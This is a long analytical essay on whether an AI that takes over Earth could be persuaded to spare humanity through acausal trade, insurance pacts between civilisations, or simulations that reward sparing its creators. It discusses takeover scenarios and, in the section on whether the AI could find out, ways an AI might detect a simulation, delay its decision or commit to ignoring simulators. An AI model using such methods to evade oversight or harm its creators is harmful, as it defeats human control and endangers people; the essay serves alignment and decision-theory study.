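Greenblatt's example has three planets. Each has an independent 50 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, and each would give up a thousandth of its future resources to avoid extinction. The pact cuts each civilisation's chance of dying from one in two to one in eight, because they die only if all three lose control. If only one keeps control, it divides its thousandth between the other two planets' AIs, and each AI receives enough to make up for a delay of 2.5 million years at Ord's rate.

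More generally, let s be the share of members that survive and x the share of its universe that each survivor spends. Each victorious AI is then offered

x × s / (1 − s)

of a universe. Soares summarised the scheme with much less generous figures. The survivors spend a millionth of their resources, and only one civilisation in a thousand survives, so about a billionth of a universe is available for each victim. The AI demands a thousand times what it gives up, because the payment is far away, arranging the deal uses resources, and others may be making offers too. It therefore spends a trillionth of its own universe on its creators.

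A trillionth of the affectable universe contains about 2 billion stars, but it would compensate the AI for less than two days of delay if it had to postpone its expansion to keep Earth habitable. It might be enough for uploads, which Greenblatt thought would take about that much of the AI's resources. Soares also suspected that an AI might toss quantum coins and spare humans in only a tiny share of branches. With these figures, a trillionth would compensate for a year's delay in one branch out of 200.

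Matolcsi also came to think of his own proposal as insurance. He added that young civilisations don't know how large their universe is compared with others. Those that align their AIs and find that their universe is unusually large could rescue the rest. He expected them to carry out this pact much as they would his original scheme.

### When everyone fails together

The pact works only if its members do not all fail together. Suppose each has an 85 per cent chance of losing control, roughly Soares's estimate for humanity. If there are many members and their fates are independent, about 15 per cent will keep control and can help rescue the others. If they all share one fate, each member's risk is still 85 per cent, but the pact is worthless because no member will be able to help whenever another needs rescuing.

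Soares thinks there is a decent chance that civilisations' failures to align AI are extremely closely correlated. Alignment may be manageable for a much more competent civilisation but far beyond Earth and any aliens who resemble us. In that case, he thinks, joining with those aliens would be little better than relying on all the branches of human history that have split off in the past 12,000 years.

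Greenblatt accepted that failures could be highly correlated but thought it very unlikely that almost every civilisation would fail. He asked Soares to imagine all the civilisations that seemed to Soares about as competent as humanity. Even if humanity lost and alignment turned out to be among the hardest tenth of cases, Greenblatt expected more than one in a thousand of these civilisations to keep control, which he thought should easily be enough. His own estimates were more hopeful. He put the chance of a takeover here at about 35 per cent and guessed that 30 per cent of similar civilisations would avoid one even in the worst tenth of cases.

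Whether one in a thousand is enough depends on how much the survivors spend. The table keeps Soares's assumption that the AI demands a thousand times what it gives up, and uses Ord's rate for the loss from delay.

| Share of members that survive | Delay covered if survivors spend a millionth | Delay covered if survivors spend a thousandth |
|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | About 2 years | About 2,000 years |
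| 15 per cent | About 11 months | About 900 years |
| One in a thousand | Less than 2 days | About 5 years |
| One in a million | Less than 3 minutes | Less than 2 days |
| One in a billion | About a sixth of a second | Less than 3 minutes |

The survivors easily meet Greenblatt's threshold if they spend a thousandth, as in his three-planet example, but not if they spend only a millionth. If failures are as closely correlated as Soares fears, even a thousandth may be far too little.

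Members could make their failures less correlated by including civilisations with very different biology, institutions or methods of building AI. But the civilisations least likely to fail alongside humanity may also be the least likely to fail at all, which would give them less reason to join.

### Why would a safe civilisation join?

Soares compares humanity to a lifelong smoker with a grapefruit-sized tumour in his throat. Nobody with healthy lungs would join a cancer insurance pool with him. He might argue that healthy people would have joined before anyone knew who had tumours, but they can reply that they don't smoke. He might still receive charity. Similarly, competent civilisations, with a little more thought, can see that they are likely to succeed and decline to insure those that are likely to fail.

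Greenblatt replied that the smoker would have wanted to join at the age of ten. He imagined a selfish society in which each child has a one in ten chance of growing up to own a galaxy. If those who became rich gave up a millionth of their galaxies, each of the others would receive the equivalent of about 11,000 stars, which should pay for excellent health care. Most ten-year-olds would do well to agree. He thought people rarely make such broad agreements because of irrationality, legal obstacles and adverse selection, the tendency of people at higher risk to be keener on insurance.

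Soares accepts that competent civilisations might make transfers of this general kind. He thinks some will study the points where their own history could have gone wrong and compensate the AIs in those branches for sparing people. He thinks they would do this even without having promised it in advance, because they would prefer a multiverse in which everyone lives and the successful branches are slightly poorer.

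Soares doubts that other civilisations would spend much on humanity. A competent civilisation with a few rogues who might launch an AI too early knows what could go wrong. It can probably predict that AI's goals quite precisely and make it an offer to protect its own people. Soares expects such opportunities to use up the resources that civilisations set aside for insurance. Like Habryka, he also wonders why a surviving civilisation would not simply recreate the dead in its own universe.

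Greenblatt thought Soares was wrongly assuming that humanity would have to trick civilisations much more competent than itself. The pact could consist entirely of civilisations that looked equally likely to fail. Soares gave humanity about a 15 per cent chance of avoiding a takeover, so humans had a reasonable chance of being the ones who contributed. They did not need to settle the details now, only to make good decisions later if they avoided a takeover.

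This reply is good if the 15 per cent reflects real variation among similar civilisations, but weaker if it only reflects Soares's uncertainty about whether they all succeed or all fail. His smoker and correlation objections are therefore closely connected. A more varied pool has more survivors, but they are more likely to feel that they were never at much risk.

Even an insurance pool with enough resources might secure the wrong outcome. Soares worried that aliens would not know how to buy what humans would want on reflection. For example, they might arrange for each person to have freedom and a budget of wishes, which many people might not survive. An agreement to leave humans alone on Earth would be easier to specify, but the AI would have to accept the delay.

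### A deal about a digit of pi

Greenblatt's smoker can appeal to a time when nobody knew who would get cancer. Civilisations may instead be unsure how hard alignment is. That could be a logical fact, which follows from mathematics and computer science and is the same in every branch. A sufficiently capable thinker could discover it without observing the world. Greenblatt compared the pact to a counterfactual mugging in which the predictor uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

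Suppose the stakes are the same as before, but the millionth digit replaces the coin, with odd counting as heads and even as tails. You calculate the digit and find that it is even, so the predictor asks for your $100. The forum post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* supports paying by imagining an AI that cannot calculate the digit but has to write a successor that can. For the AI, telling the successor to pay is the same as accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. Since the two outcomes are equally likely from the AI's point of view, that is a good bet, and the AI should want its successor to pay.

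*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes the resulting conflict. An agent that cannot calculate the digit should agree to pay, but a more capable agent, to which the digit is as obvious as 1 = 1, should apparently refuse. Yet if the first agent were designing the second, it would design it to pay. The more capable agent's refusal therefore conflicts with what it would have wanted before it became capable.

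Greenblatt's planets face the same conflict. Suppose each can work out whether its risk of takeover is 99.99999 per cent or 0.0000001 per cent. Before doing so, each puts the risk at 50 per cent and wants the pact. Afterwards, the safe planets would be giving up resources to insure against a one-in-a-billion risk. Greenblatt argued that they should still keep the pact, because they would all have wanted it before they knew which kind of planet they were.

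It is unclear how far this reasoning should go. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* asked whether you should still pay if the predictor replaced the digit of pi with the 10,000th positive integer, then with the smallest non-negative integer, and finally with "0". Few people can imagine not knowing whether zero is even. An updateless agent needs a rule for deciding which facts to treat as unknown, and there is no agreed rule. The difficulty of alignment is less obvious than a fact about zero, but it is more closely tied to how an agent understands the world than a distant digit of pi is.

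The question may not have a definite meaning. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* considered the case where the digit is really odd. To decide whether to reward you, the predictor has to work out whether you would have paid after finding that the digit was even. But a correct check would have shown that it was odd. The predictor could suppose that your check had malfunctioned, but then it would be predicting how you behave when you make mistakes. Similarly, if alignment is far too hard for humanity, it is unclear what humans would have done in a world where the same methods worked.

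An agent can also exploit a predictor that handles this badly. Suppose the predictor tells an imaginary version of the agent that the digit is even. The imaginary agent calculates that the digit is odd and realises that it is imaginary. It can then promise to pay at no cost, and the real agent collects $10,000. If the digit really is even, the agent confirms this and refuses to pay. Soares concludes that the predictor has to do considerable work before an agent has any reason to pay in reality.

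The odds are also uncertain because, as *The many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging* points out, they depend on how the predictor chose its question. A digit at a random place in pi seems equally likely to be odd or even, but the first digit of a number raised to an enormous power has about a 61 per cent chance of being odd, because low digits are more common there. There is no comparable way to calculate the prior probability that alignment is easy, so the members of a pact might disagree about a fair premium.

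An agent that decides as if it were still ignorant may also have to pay repeatedly. In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, the predictor comes back a week after an ordinary counterfactual mugging and asks for another payment based on the same coin toss. The original odds have not changed, so an updateless agent has the same reason to pay again. At $100 a week, it would lose $5,200 in a year over a coin that it knew from the beginning had landed against it. A surviving civilisation might likewise receive claims from many insurance pools, each based on something it once did not know.

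An agent could avoid some of these difficulties by being updateless about what it observes but not about what it calculates. It would then never have a reason to avoid thinking. But it would leave the pact once it had calculated that it was one of the safe civilisations, so it would give up the gains that Greenblatt wants to protect.

Even Dai no longer fully endorses updateless decision theory. In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, he said it still seemed better than any other specific approach he knew but had many open problems. Another commenter, Anthony DiGiovanni, said he cared only about the real world and saw no independent reason to act as if he also cared about worlds that do not exist. Dai found this puzzling because DiGiovanni would sometimes want to bind his future self, even though that future self would know more about which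 world is real.

### Who is making the agreement?

Soares suggested thinking of the predictor as paying you to decide without using some fact, even if you know it. You should then judge, also without using the fact, whether the payment is worth more than the knowledge you are giving up. Ignoring a late digit of pi may do you little harm, provided that nobody picked the digit to cheat you, but ignoring how competent you are could affect almost everything you think.

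He therefore compared the pact to a contract that is void if you read the fine print. Civilisations may join only if their decision does not depend on their competence and they do not reason about the pact especially well. He thought competent civilisations would rightly suspect weaker ones of wishful thinking about joining a lower-risk insurance pool. By the time competent civilisations considered the pact, they would already have found better ways to protect themselves.

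James Faville, another commenter, replied that this objection misidentifies who would make the agreement. It would be the aligned AI that humanity might eventually build, not humans today, who cannot predict aliens well enough to base their decisions on them and have no means of rescuing anyone. The AI's reasoning need not depend closely on how competent its makers were, so it could ignore their competence without reasoning badly in general.

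Faville separated two kinds of facts about a civilisation. Physical facts describe its history, including who worked on AI and what they did. Logical facts determine what sort of AI a civilisation with that history would build. Other agents could take into account all the physical facts up to about the present, but ignore the logical facts that would reveal whether alignment succeeds. They would then multiply the resources of humanity's future AI by the chance that it comes to exist. On Soares's figures, that chance is about 15 per cent rather than 2⁻⁷⁵.

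This largely answers the objection that only poor reasoners would join. But it also requires the agents on the other side to ignore the same logical facts. If humanity was always going to fail, its aligned AI never exists and never gives anyone anything in return. Faville accepts that civilisations seeking insurance might not want such a partner. They are trying to make their own survival more certain, so they may prefer to deal with agents that really exist.

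He expects more interest from AIs that do not need insurance themselves. An updateless paperclip AI with linear values could accept a low chance of success if it was offered enough in return, much as an ordinary insurer takes on a risk that its customer cannot bear. At a 15 per cent chance of success, it would want more than 5.7 planets from the aligned AI for every planet it gave up. Faville pointed out that such an AI would expect to profit from the deal, so the aligned AI would not be competing for a limited insurance budget.

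The AI that takes over Earth could be one of these partners, but only if it is updateless about the difficulty of alignment. An ordinary EDT agent would stop expecting anything in return once it worked out that humanity never had a chance of solving alignment, and having just defeated its creators, it would be in a good position to work this out. Faville was unsure how strongly AIs built on Earth would converge on updatelessness. He also noted that finding a suitable partner might use more resources than the trade was worth.

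If some similar civilisations actually succeed, the AI need not be updateless, because they can give it real planets in return for sparing its creators. But the survivors would have to keep the pact after learning that they were safe, so the dispute about past ignorance still matters for them, even when it does not for the AI.

### The participants' odds

Faville guessed that humanity had a 30 per cent chance of surviving a misaligned AI "to a substantial extent" through some sort of insurance trade, if humanity did not survive in a way that took fewer resources. He gave another 15 per cent to cooperation between agents that treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents elsewhere will do, and 10 per cent to similar schemes with important differences.

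Greenblatt put the chance that insurance would matter at about 35 per cent on his own view of the risk from AI, and at about 20 per cent on Soares's more pessimistic view. He called this a wild guess, and it assumes that other agents' kindness has not already achieved most of what additional payments could. All these figures are personal guesses that rest on different conditions, so they cannot be compared directly.

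Soares did not give a probability, but he expected the insurance pool to contribute very little compared with other possibilities, such as nearby aliens buying stored copies of human minds. He noticed that people who say they would rescue aliens rarely add that the aliens must have been willing to do the same for them, which suggests that kindness motivates them more than a contract does. After a private discussion with Matolcsi, he conceded that the share of aliens acting out of contractual obligation was "not vanishingly small", although his earlier arguments had implied that it was. Greenblatt also thought insurance less likely to save humanity than kindness, which would not depend on knowing whether humans would have done the same.

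## Rewards delivered through simulations

A CDT agent ignores all the rewards described so far, but it would have an ordinary reason to spare its creators if the people offering the reward could watch it. Suppose a successful civilisation runs a realistic simulation in which a young AI takes over a planet, and gives the AI real resources if it leaves the people there alone. An AI in the real world gets nothing for sparing its creators, but if it cannot tell whether it is in the simulation, it may spare them in case it is.

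### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004) puts a human in this position. Dr. Evil, safe from attack in a battle station on the moon, is about to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force tells him in a message, which he knows to be true, that it has just created a duplicate of him in a replica of the station. The two have the same experiences, including reading the message. The Force will treat the duplicate well if he surrenders within ten minutes and torture him if he doesn't.

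Elga thinks the threat should move Dr. Evil even if he doesn't care what happens to a duplicate, because he can no longer be sure that he isn't the duplicate. Both men remember growing up as Dr. Evil, so he can't use his memories to work out which one he is. Elga's principle is that if you know your world contains several people in states that feel exactly like yours, you should think you are equally likely to be any of them. Dr. Evil should therefore put the chance that he is the duplicate at one half, and surrender. He needs no acausal reasoning for this, because if he is the duplicate, surrendering will cause the Force to treat him well.

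Elga defends equal odds with a thought experiment. Researchers duplicate a man called Al while he sleeps and toss a coin that has a 10 per cent chance of landing heads. They wake only Al if it lands heads, and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Elga argues that whoever wakes up has learned nothing about the coin, so he should still give heads a 10 per cent chance. Together with two less controversial assumptions, this implies that if both were woken, each should think he is equally likely to be Al or the duplicate.

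Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, reply that the argument is circular. Suppose that Al, if he woke up alongside his duplicate, would be 90 per cent sure of being Al. Waking up alone would then be strong evidence of heads, and his confidence in heads should rise to

(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 50 per cent.

It stays at 10 per cent only if he already thinks the two identities are equally likely. Azhar and colleagues still find equal odds a reasonable default, and they agree that Dr. Evil should surrender if he fears torture more than he enjoys his plans. Weatherson (2005), however, argues in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?* that principles like Elga's confuse risk, where there is good reason to assign a particular probability, with uncertainty, where there is not. He thinks Al might do better to have a range of probabilities.

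### From Dr. Evil to AI

Nelson's 2007 plan to switch off simulated AIs that set out to destroy humanity puts an AI in Dr. Evil's position. Nelson came across Elga's paper later that year and guessed that Elga, if he answered honestly, would say that he himself would not surrender.

Nelson (2007), in *Things that could go wrong*, listed six ways an AI could be "deterrence-proof". It might destroy the world before it considered whether it was in a simulation. It might wrongly dismiss the possibility through faulty reasoning. Its makers might program it to assume that its world was real because they believed theirs was, or it might evolve to assume this because the assumption was useful. It might create many simulated copies of itself. It might have goals that concerned only things outside any simulation. Its goals might also include refusing to let anyone manipulate it. Nelson considered the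 AI irrational in the first four cases, because AIs in its position would do better on average if they took seriously the possibility that they were in a simulation.

All six failures are on the AI's side. By 2012, in *Things that could go wrong (version 2)*, Nelson was also worried about the simulators. They might lack the resources to run a useful simulation, the AI might escape from it and devastate their civilisation, or they might think it wrong to create minds for this purpose. He also gave AIXItl, a theoretical design for a general AI, as an example of an AI that could not respond as intended, because it cannot act sensibly once it knows of a computer as powerful as itself, and any simulator would have one. He pointed out that humans have heard simulation arguments too and never change their behaviour because of them.

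Bostrom calls this idea "anthropic capture". The EA Forum's definition covers any case in which an AI thinks it might be in a simulation and tries to behave in ways its simulators will reward. *Superintelligence 13* separates anthropic capture from incentives such as rewards the AI cannot forge. This is odd, because anthropic capture removes none of the AI's abilities and only changes its beliefs about what will be rewarded. The definition doesn't specify what the simulators want, and an AI that doesn't know this has no particular reason to spare anyone.

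### Matolcsi's test

Matolcsi filled that gap in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. He proposes that a successful humanity should run many simulations of societies that are about to build a powerful AI. He wants to influence an AI that is just capable enough to take over the world but has not yet built vastly smarter successors. If computer simulations were not convincing enough, the simulators could set aside real planets, surround them with fake stars, let life evolve there and monitor everything with tiny robots.

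Once the AI has taken over, it must stop anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave people unharmed. It must then rewrite itself so that neither it nor its successors will ever harm them, on the terms Matolcsi set for sparing Earth. It must finish the rewrite before it is intelligent or well informed enough that it could expect to see through the simulation. Until then, it must not test whether its world is real, for example by colonising space or running enormous computations. Matolcsi would let it take as long as it needed to make the rewrite reliable.

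The simulators then check the result with the help of their own aligned superintelligences. If the AI has done a good job, they reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe, which it can use as it likes as long as it doesn't torture sentient beings. Matolcsi would add another ten if the AI improved Earth in ways that he approved of and Earth's inhabitants did not object to, such as ending animal suffering. If the AI harms people or starts testing its world, the simulators stop it. They might let it keep running on a server, but it can expect nothing more.

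An AI in the real world that follows the same policy gives up very little, because after the rewrite it is free to conquer the rest of the universe. As it expands, it will become more confident that its world is real, since few simulators would create one so large, but by then it can no longer turn on the people it left behind.

Matolcsi designed a more demanding test for an AI that only wants to survive or to finish some limited task. To pass, the AI would have to build a successor aligned with humans and hand over power, keeping only some protection and enough room for its task. The simulators would guarantee its survival if it did this, give it a 50 per cent chance if it merely left people alone, and give it at most a 25 per cent chance if it harmed them. Suppose the AI thinks it is in a simulation with probability 2/3 and expects to survive in the real world whatever it does. Its overall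 chance of survival is 100 per cent if it hands over power, 67 per cent if it leaves people alone and at most 50 per cent if it harms them.

To avoid encouraging takeovers, Matolcsi would also reward an AI that could have schemed but let its makers train its values away. The simulators would save a copy of the original AI and revive it afterwards. He later accepted that the demand for a handover would probably fail, because other simulators could make equally large demands of the same AI.

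### The odds of being in a simulation

Suppose half of all civilisations keep control of their AI, and each of these later runs two simulations of an AI that took over. Out of 100 civilisations, 50 lose control to a real AI, and the other 50 create 100 simulated ones between them. A young AI that cannot tell the difference should put the chance that it is in a simulation at 100/150, or 2/3. More generally, if a share s of civilisations succeed and each runs n simulations, the chance is

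r = sn / (sn + 1 − s).

The simulators can make up for a low success rate by running more simulations. If only 1 per cent of civilisations succeed, each successful one has to run 198 simulations to raise r to 2/3.

Elga's principle supports this calculation if the civilisations all exist in the same world, as they might in a very large universe. The principle is not enough to support it if there is only one civilisation and the AI doesn't know whether that civilisation was going to succeed. There are then two possible worlds, one with a single real AI and one with two simulated ones. Elga calls it absurd to give equal probability to every indistinguishable position across different possible worlds, since you would then have to think yourself as likely to be a brain in a vat as a person with a body.

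The AI's situation then has the same structure as the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory in between. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) agrees with Elga that whenever she wakes, she should give heads a probability of 1/3. An AI that reasons this way again puts the chance that it is in a simulation at 2/3. Others think Beauty learns nothing about the coin by waking, so she should keep the probability of heads at 1/2. An AI that agrees with them puts the chance that it is in a simulation at 1/2, however many simulations its simulators run.

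At ten planets for one, an AI that wants paperclips should spare its creators if

10r > 1 − r, or r > 1/11,

so both answers are high enough. They lead to different choices when success is rare. Suppose the success rate is 1 per cent and a successful humanity would run 198 simulations. An AI that accepts Elga's answer puts r at 2/3 and expects about 6.7 planets from sparing, against a third of a planet from killing. An AI that rejects it puts r at 1 per cent, expects 0.1 planets from sparing and 0.99 from killing, and kills. The simulators could still win it over, but only by offering more than 99 planets in each simulation. If an AI agreed with Weatherson and had only a range of probabilities that included 1/11, the calculation would not tell it what to do.

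The AI also has to estimate how often civilisations succeed, and Matolcsi suggested several ways to keep it from becoming confident that they almost never do. The simulators could make the simulated humans less competent than real ones, so that an AI with incompetent creators would suspect that better-organised humans existed outside. They could simulate small universes, so that it would suspect the outer one was much larger and its owners much richer. They could also tamper with the AI's thinking so that it made a falsely low estimate, which would give a real AI reason to doubt its own. Matolcsi was unsure whether this last idea was ethical.

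### When the number of simulations matters

Soares tested the proposal with an extreme case. Suppose humanity survives in one branch in a billion, and the survivors there simulate the AI a trillion times. Weighted by measure, the simulated AIs outnumber the real ones by 1,000 to one. If an AI counts its own experiences and wants as many as possible to include a high reward signal, nearly everything it cares about happens in the simulations. The survivors can therefore influence it just by running more simulations, although Soares thinks a sensible AI would treat the prospect of low rewards as a threat and ignore it.

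An AI that cares about the outer world wants to know how many paperclips there will be, and running it again does not make any. Let c be what it gives up by sparing in the real world and g the reward in each simulation. Sparing is better when r × g > (1 − r) × c. After substituting for r, this becomes

n × g > ((1 − s) / s) × c.

This is what successful branches would have to give in a direct trade, n × g in total. By this calculation, a million simulations with ten planets each are worth as much to the AI as one with ten million planets.

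The proposal therefore reduces to acausal trade for an EDT or LDT agent with linear values, since those offering the reward only have to predict what it will do. Matolcsi accepted this but thought it about 50 per cent likely that they would have to run some kind of simulation anyway to find out what such AIs want and which of them spare people.

A CDT agent needs a simulation, but if it has linear values, a few simulations with very large rewards are enough. Running many simulations helps mainly with AIs that care about their own survival or value each extra planet less than the last. Dividing the same total reward among more simulations would take few extra resources.

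Greenblatt doubts that CDT agents are worth much effort. He expects that an AI that responds to simulation arguments would not follow CDT. If it did, he thinks other simulators would probably persuade it to give up everything it owned, so humans would do better to deal with those simulators. Matolcsi replied to similar objections that the AI might think of a successful humanity before it thought of anyone else, and could commit itself to sparing people before it made bad deals with others. That is possible, but human survival would then depend on the order in which ideas occur to a new superintelligence.

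### Half a universe or one planet

In 2022 Soares considered a plan in which humans ask the AI for half the universe. They promise to use their half to run many copies of the AI, and to give it 1 per cent of the universe if the copies cooperate. An AI that complies ends up with 51 per cent of the universe, counting the half it kept and the 1 per cent it gets back. An AI that refuses keeps the whole universe, and it risks nothing by refusing because the humans never get to run any copies.

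Asking for one planet instead would not rescue this plan by itself. As long as the humans have only what the AI gives them, they can never pay back more than they received. Matolcsi's payers have their own resources, because they live in worlds where humans kept control, and they offer more than they ask for. In Greenblatt's version, sparing people takes less than a hundred-millionth of the AI's universe, and the AI gets a millionth of another universe of equal measure. It ends up with at least

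1 − 0.00000001 + 0.000001 = 1.00000099 universes.

Soares at first thought that his trillion-copy example defeated this proposal as well, because all the resources in a billionth of the branches could not compensate for losing a universe. He withdrew the objection when Greenblatt pointed out that the humans were asking for only one planet. In that example, the AI wants about a billion planets from each surviving branch, and a trillion copies with ten planets each would get ten trillion planets. Compensating for a year's delay would be much harder, because at this success rate it would take a fifth of the survivors' universe.

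### Could the AI find out?

Soares expects a superintelligence to know when it has reached the real world, which must contain far more computing power than any simulation running inside it. The AI could try problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as factoring very large numbers. Correct answers would show that somebody has a lot of computing power. The AI could also make brilliant trades on the stock market and study the reaction, which might be hard to fake without simulating a great many human brains. The writer Gwern suggested a cruder test to Nelson: using more and more computing power to see whether the AI's world runs out of it.

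Matolcsi agrees that humans could not fool a superintelligence with today's technology. But a civilisation that owned galaxies could factor any number that an AI on one planet could, and it could also alter what the AI saw or thought. The AI does not know how much computing power the outer world has, or even whether the same physics applies there. If the simulators used a real planet and faked only the stars, the stock market would be real too. The tests therefore seem much weaker against the simulators Matolcsi has in mind than against the AI's own makers.

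Soares later accepted part of this, agreeing that the simulators could wait for intelligent life to evolve naturally in their territory and build a misaligned AI, then treat that as the test. But he did not see why they should hide. Instead of secretly watching the AI and paying it two stars for giving its creators one, they could introduce themselves, buy the creators for one star and give the creators the other. He therefore considers this version equivalent to an AI selling its creators to nearby aliens. Matolcsi would still run some artificial simulations, to influence an AI that eventually learned there were no friendly aliens within reach.

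The AI might prefer to delay its decision, keeping people alive until it was clever enough to know whether its world was real, and killing them if it was. A commenter on Matolcsi's proposal pointed out that the AI would then not have to give up Earth's sunlight permanently. Another replied that most of what the AI loses by sparing people is lost early, before it is that clever.

Matolcsi's deadline is a better answer, because an AI that waits too long gets no planets if it is in a simulation. With r at 2/3, waiting saves the AI at most a third of a planet in expectation and loses it 6.7 planets in expectation. Even a CDT agent should rewrite itself to commit before the deadline, since the rewrite causes the reward. But the AI has to bind all its successors while it is still young, which means solving its own alignment problem, and an AI in the middle of a fight for control might not do this.

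An AI could also commit itself in the opposite direction, by making itself unable to consider simulations at all. A commenter on Nelson's plan worked out when this would pay for an AI with a single task to finish. Suppose it finishes with probability b if it destroys Earth in the real world, and with probability m if it cooperates, whether or not it is in a simulation. If it ignores the simulators, they switch it off, so it finishes only if its world is real. Ignoring them is better when

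b × (1 − r) > m.

With r at 2/3, destroying Earth would have to make the AI more than three times as likely to finish. That seems unlikely once the AI has firm control, because humans could do little to stop it.

### What else might simulators want?

Soares sees no particular reason for simulators to reward kindness to humans. He says they might reward an AI for being good at achieving its own goals, or for making corkscrews as well as paperclips. Matolcsi answers that the AI should ask who would want to simulate Earth at this moment in its history. The descendants of the people who lived through it are an obvious guess, and he thinks descendants who stayed in control would have at least as much reason to simulate it as a misaligned AI would. He accepts that the AI might think of so many other candidates that it gave up guessing. Michael Vassar, commenting on *Things that could go wrong*,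 added that even a tiny chance of an infinite payoff in the real world could outweigh anything the simulators could offer.

A victorious AI could run simulations too. Elga worried that Dr. Evil could similarly have protected himself in advance by filling his station with hundreds of brains in the same state as his own, each facing torture if it surrendered. The Philosophy Defense Force could have responded with thousands of brains, and Dr. Evil with millions. Elga disliked the thought that the fate of the Earth might depend on a "brain race".

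If humans succeed 1 per cent of the time and then run a million simulations, a young AI should be about 99.99 per cent sure that it is in one of them. If every victorious AI also runs a million simulations of its own youth, the probability of being in a human simulation falls to about 1 per cent. But the AI-run simulations alone give a paperclip AI no reason to kill anyone. It is still about 10,000 times as likely to be in a human simulation as in the real world, so the ten planets matter far more than the one.

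The older AI would have to reward its younger copies for killing, and it has little to offer them. If it gave a copy a planet, the copy would turn the planet into paperclips, which the older AI would have done anyway. An AI that cares about its own survival is easier to protect, because its older self could let every copy live. Matolcsi did not know whether such an AI would hand over power. He still expected it to spare people, since that would take few resources and improve its chances if humans were running the simulation.

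Some AIs may refuse to give up a planet they can see for a reward from unseen simulators. Matolcsi guesses that an AI with this attitude would struggle to take over the world, but admits that some politically shrewd people would never be moved by a simulation argument. He himself believes that the same reasoning shows humans are probably in a simulation, and he tentatively concludes that this shouldn't affect what they do, although he sometimes tries to pray in case anyone answers. He thinks an AI's situation is different because it can read his proposal, while humans have no clear idea of what their simulators want.

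### The people inside

A million simulations of today's Earth would contain about 8 quadrillion people, all living through an AI takeover. Matolcsi's rule is that everyone the simulators create should eventually be happy to have existed. He would prefer to use philosophical zombies, which behave exactly like people but have no experiences, or consenting actors from outside the simulation. If the AI would notice the difference, he would create real people and give them an afterlife good enough that even those who had suffered badly would be grateful to have existed. He concedes that, on some moral views, no afterlife can make up for certain harms.

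The simulators cannot have an actor play the AI. They also cannot promise never to create an AI with feelings, because an AI that had feelings would then know its world was real. They therefore have to risk creating one that can suffer, and Matolcsi thinks they have obligations to it even if it tries to kill everybody. He offers the server partly for this reason and partly because he does not want the AI to regard the scheme as a threat.

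Any moral rule that the simulators never break can give the AI a clue about whether it is in a simulation. For example, an AI might always be miserable but want to keep existing so that it can make paperclips. It could reason that decent simulators would never have created it, conclude that its world is real and kill everyone. Matolcsi thinks such an AI is unlikely and would rather leave this gap in the scheme than create one. If a simulated AI tried to create a miserable being to test whether its world was real, he would stop it.

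An AI with cruel goals causes a similar problem, because the simulators could not in good conscience give it ten planets. Matolcsi would look for a substitute that the AI liked equally well. An AI that loved fox-hunting might accept 30 planets of robot foxes instead of ten planets of real ones. An AI that would accept nothing the simulators were willing to give would have no reason to spare anyone.

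The simulators could reduce the moral problem by running fewer simulations and offering a larger reward in each. That would work for an AI that only wants paperclips, but an AI that cares mainly about its own survival gains nothing from a larger reward. The simulators would have to create many more worlds full of people to convince that AI that it is probably in a simulation.

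## Whether distant agents can predict the AI, and the AI them

Whether a reward comes from a lucky branch, an insurance pool or a simulator, it depends on premise 5, that each side can predict the other well enough. This requires three things. First, the distant agents have to know which AIs exist and what those AIs want. Second, they have to predict whether a particular AI would spare its creators. A civilisation might be very good at predicting an AI from its code and still not know which AIs' code to examine. Third, the AI has to know that the distant agents exist and what they reward.

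### Knowing which AIs exist

Winners who draw an AI type by lottery give up no more resources for a rare type than for a common one, if the lottery's odds match how often each type arises. Matolcsi thinks winners could get the odds right fairly easily, but Soares thought they might get them hopelessly wrong.

The effect of a mistake is easy to work out. As before, let w be the share of branches in which alignment succeeds, f the share of failures that produce a given type of AI, c what it gives up by sparing, and R what the winners pay. Let h be the chance that the lottery actually gives this type. With a perfect lottery, h equals f and the two cancel. Otherwise, the AI comes out ahead when

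R > ((1 − w) / w) × c × (f / h).

If the winners assign a type half the probability they should, the resources needed to trade with it double. Each halving of the probability is one bit of mismatch, so a mismatch of N bits multiplies the resources needed by 2^N.

Suppose alignment succeeds in 20 per cent of branches and the AI gives up one planet. With a perfect lottery, the winners must offer more than 4 planets in return. With a mismatch of 10 bits, they must offer more than 4,096. They could still do so, and even compensating for a year's delay at Ord's rate would take only about one part in 1.2 million of a winning branch's universe. With a mismatch of 75 bits, they would have to offer about 1.5 × 10²³ planets for one, or 75 for every star in the affectable universe. Winners willing to give up a thousandth of their universe to compensate for a year's delay could tolerate a mismatch of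 about 20 bits at this success rate, and about 12 if only 0.1 per cent of branches succeed.

Matolcsi's offer of ten planets leaves much less room for error. At a 20 per cent success rate, it covers a mismatch of a factor of 2.5, or little more than one bit. Suppose half of all failures produce paperclip AIs and half produce obelisk AIs, but the winners guess nine to one in favour of paperclips. The paperclip AIs would settle for slightly more than 2 planets, but the obelisk AIs would want more than 20, so they would turn down ten and kill their creators.

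The winners in that example waste nothing on AIs that never existed, but Soares worried that winners would waste nearly everything this way. He compared their task to that of a physicist trying to reconstruct the arrangement of molecules in a box of gas from its pressure and temperature, long after the gas was released from one corner. The physicist can easily write down an arrangement that fits the measurements. But if physics ran backwards from there, the gas would almost certainly not return to the corner, so the real starting point could not have produced that arrangement.

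Soares also pictured the real histories as thin, wiggly curves on a disc. It is much harder to pick a point on one of the curves than to pick any point on the disc. Distant winners would similarly struggle to tell civilisations that lost control of their AI from civilisations that merely look plausible. This kind of uncertainty is usually measured by entropy, where N bits correspond to 2^N equally likely possibilities. If the winners' lottery has N bits more entropy than the real distribution, the chance it gives a typical real AI is about 2^N times too small.

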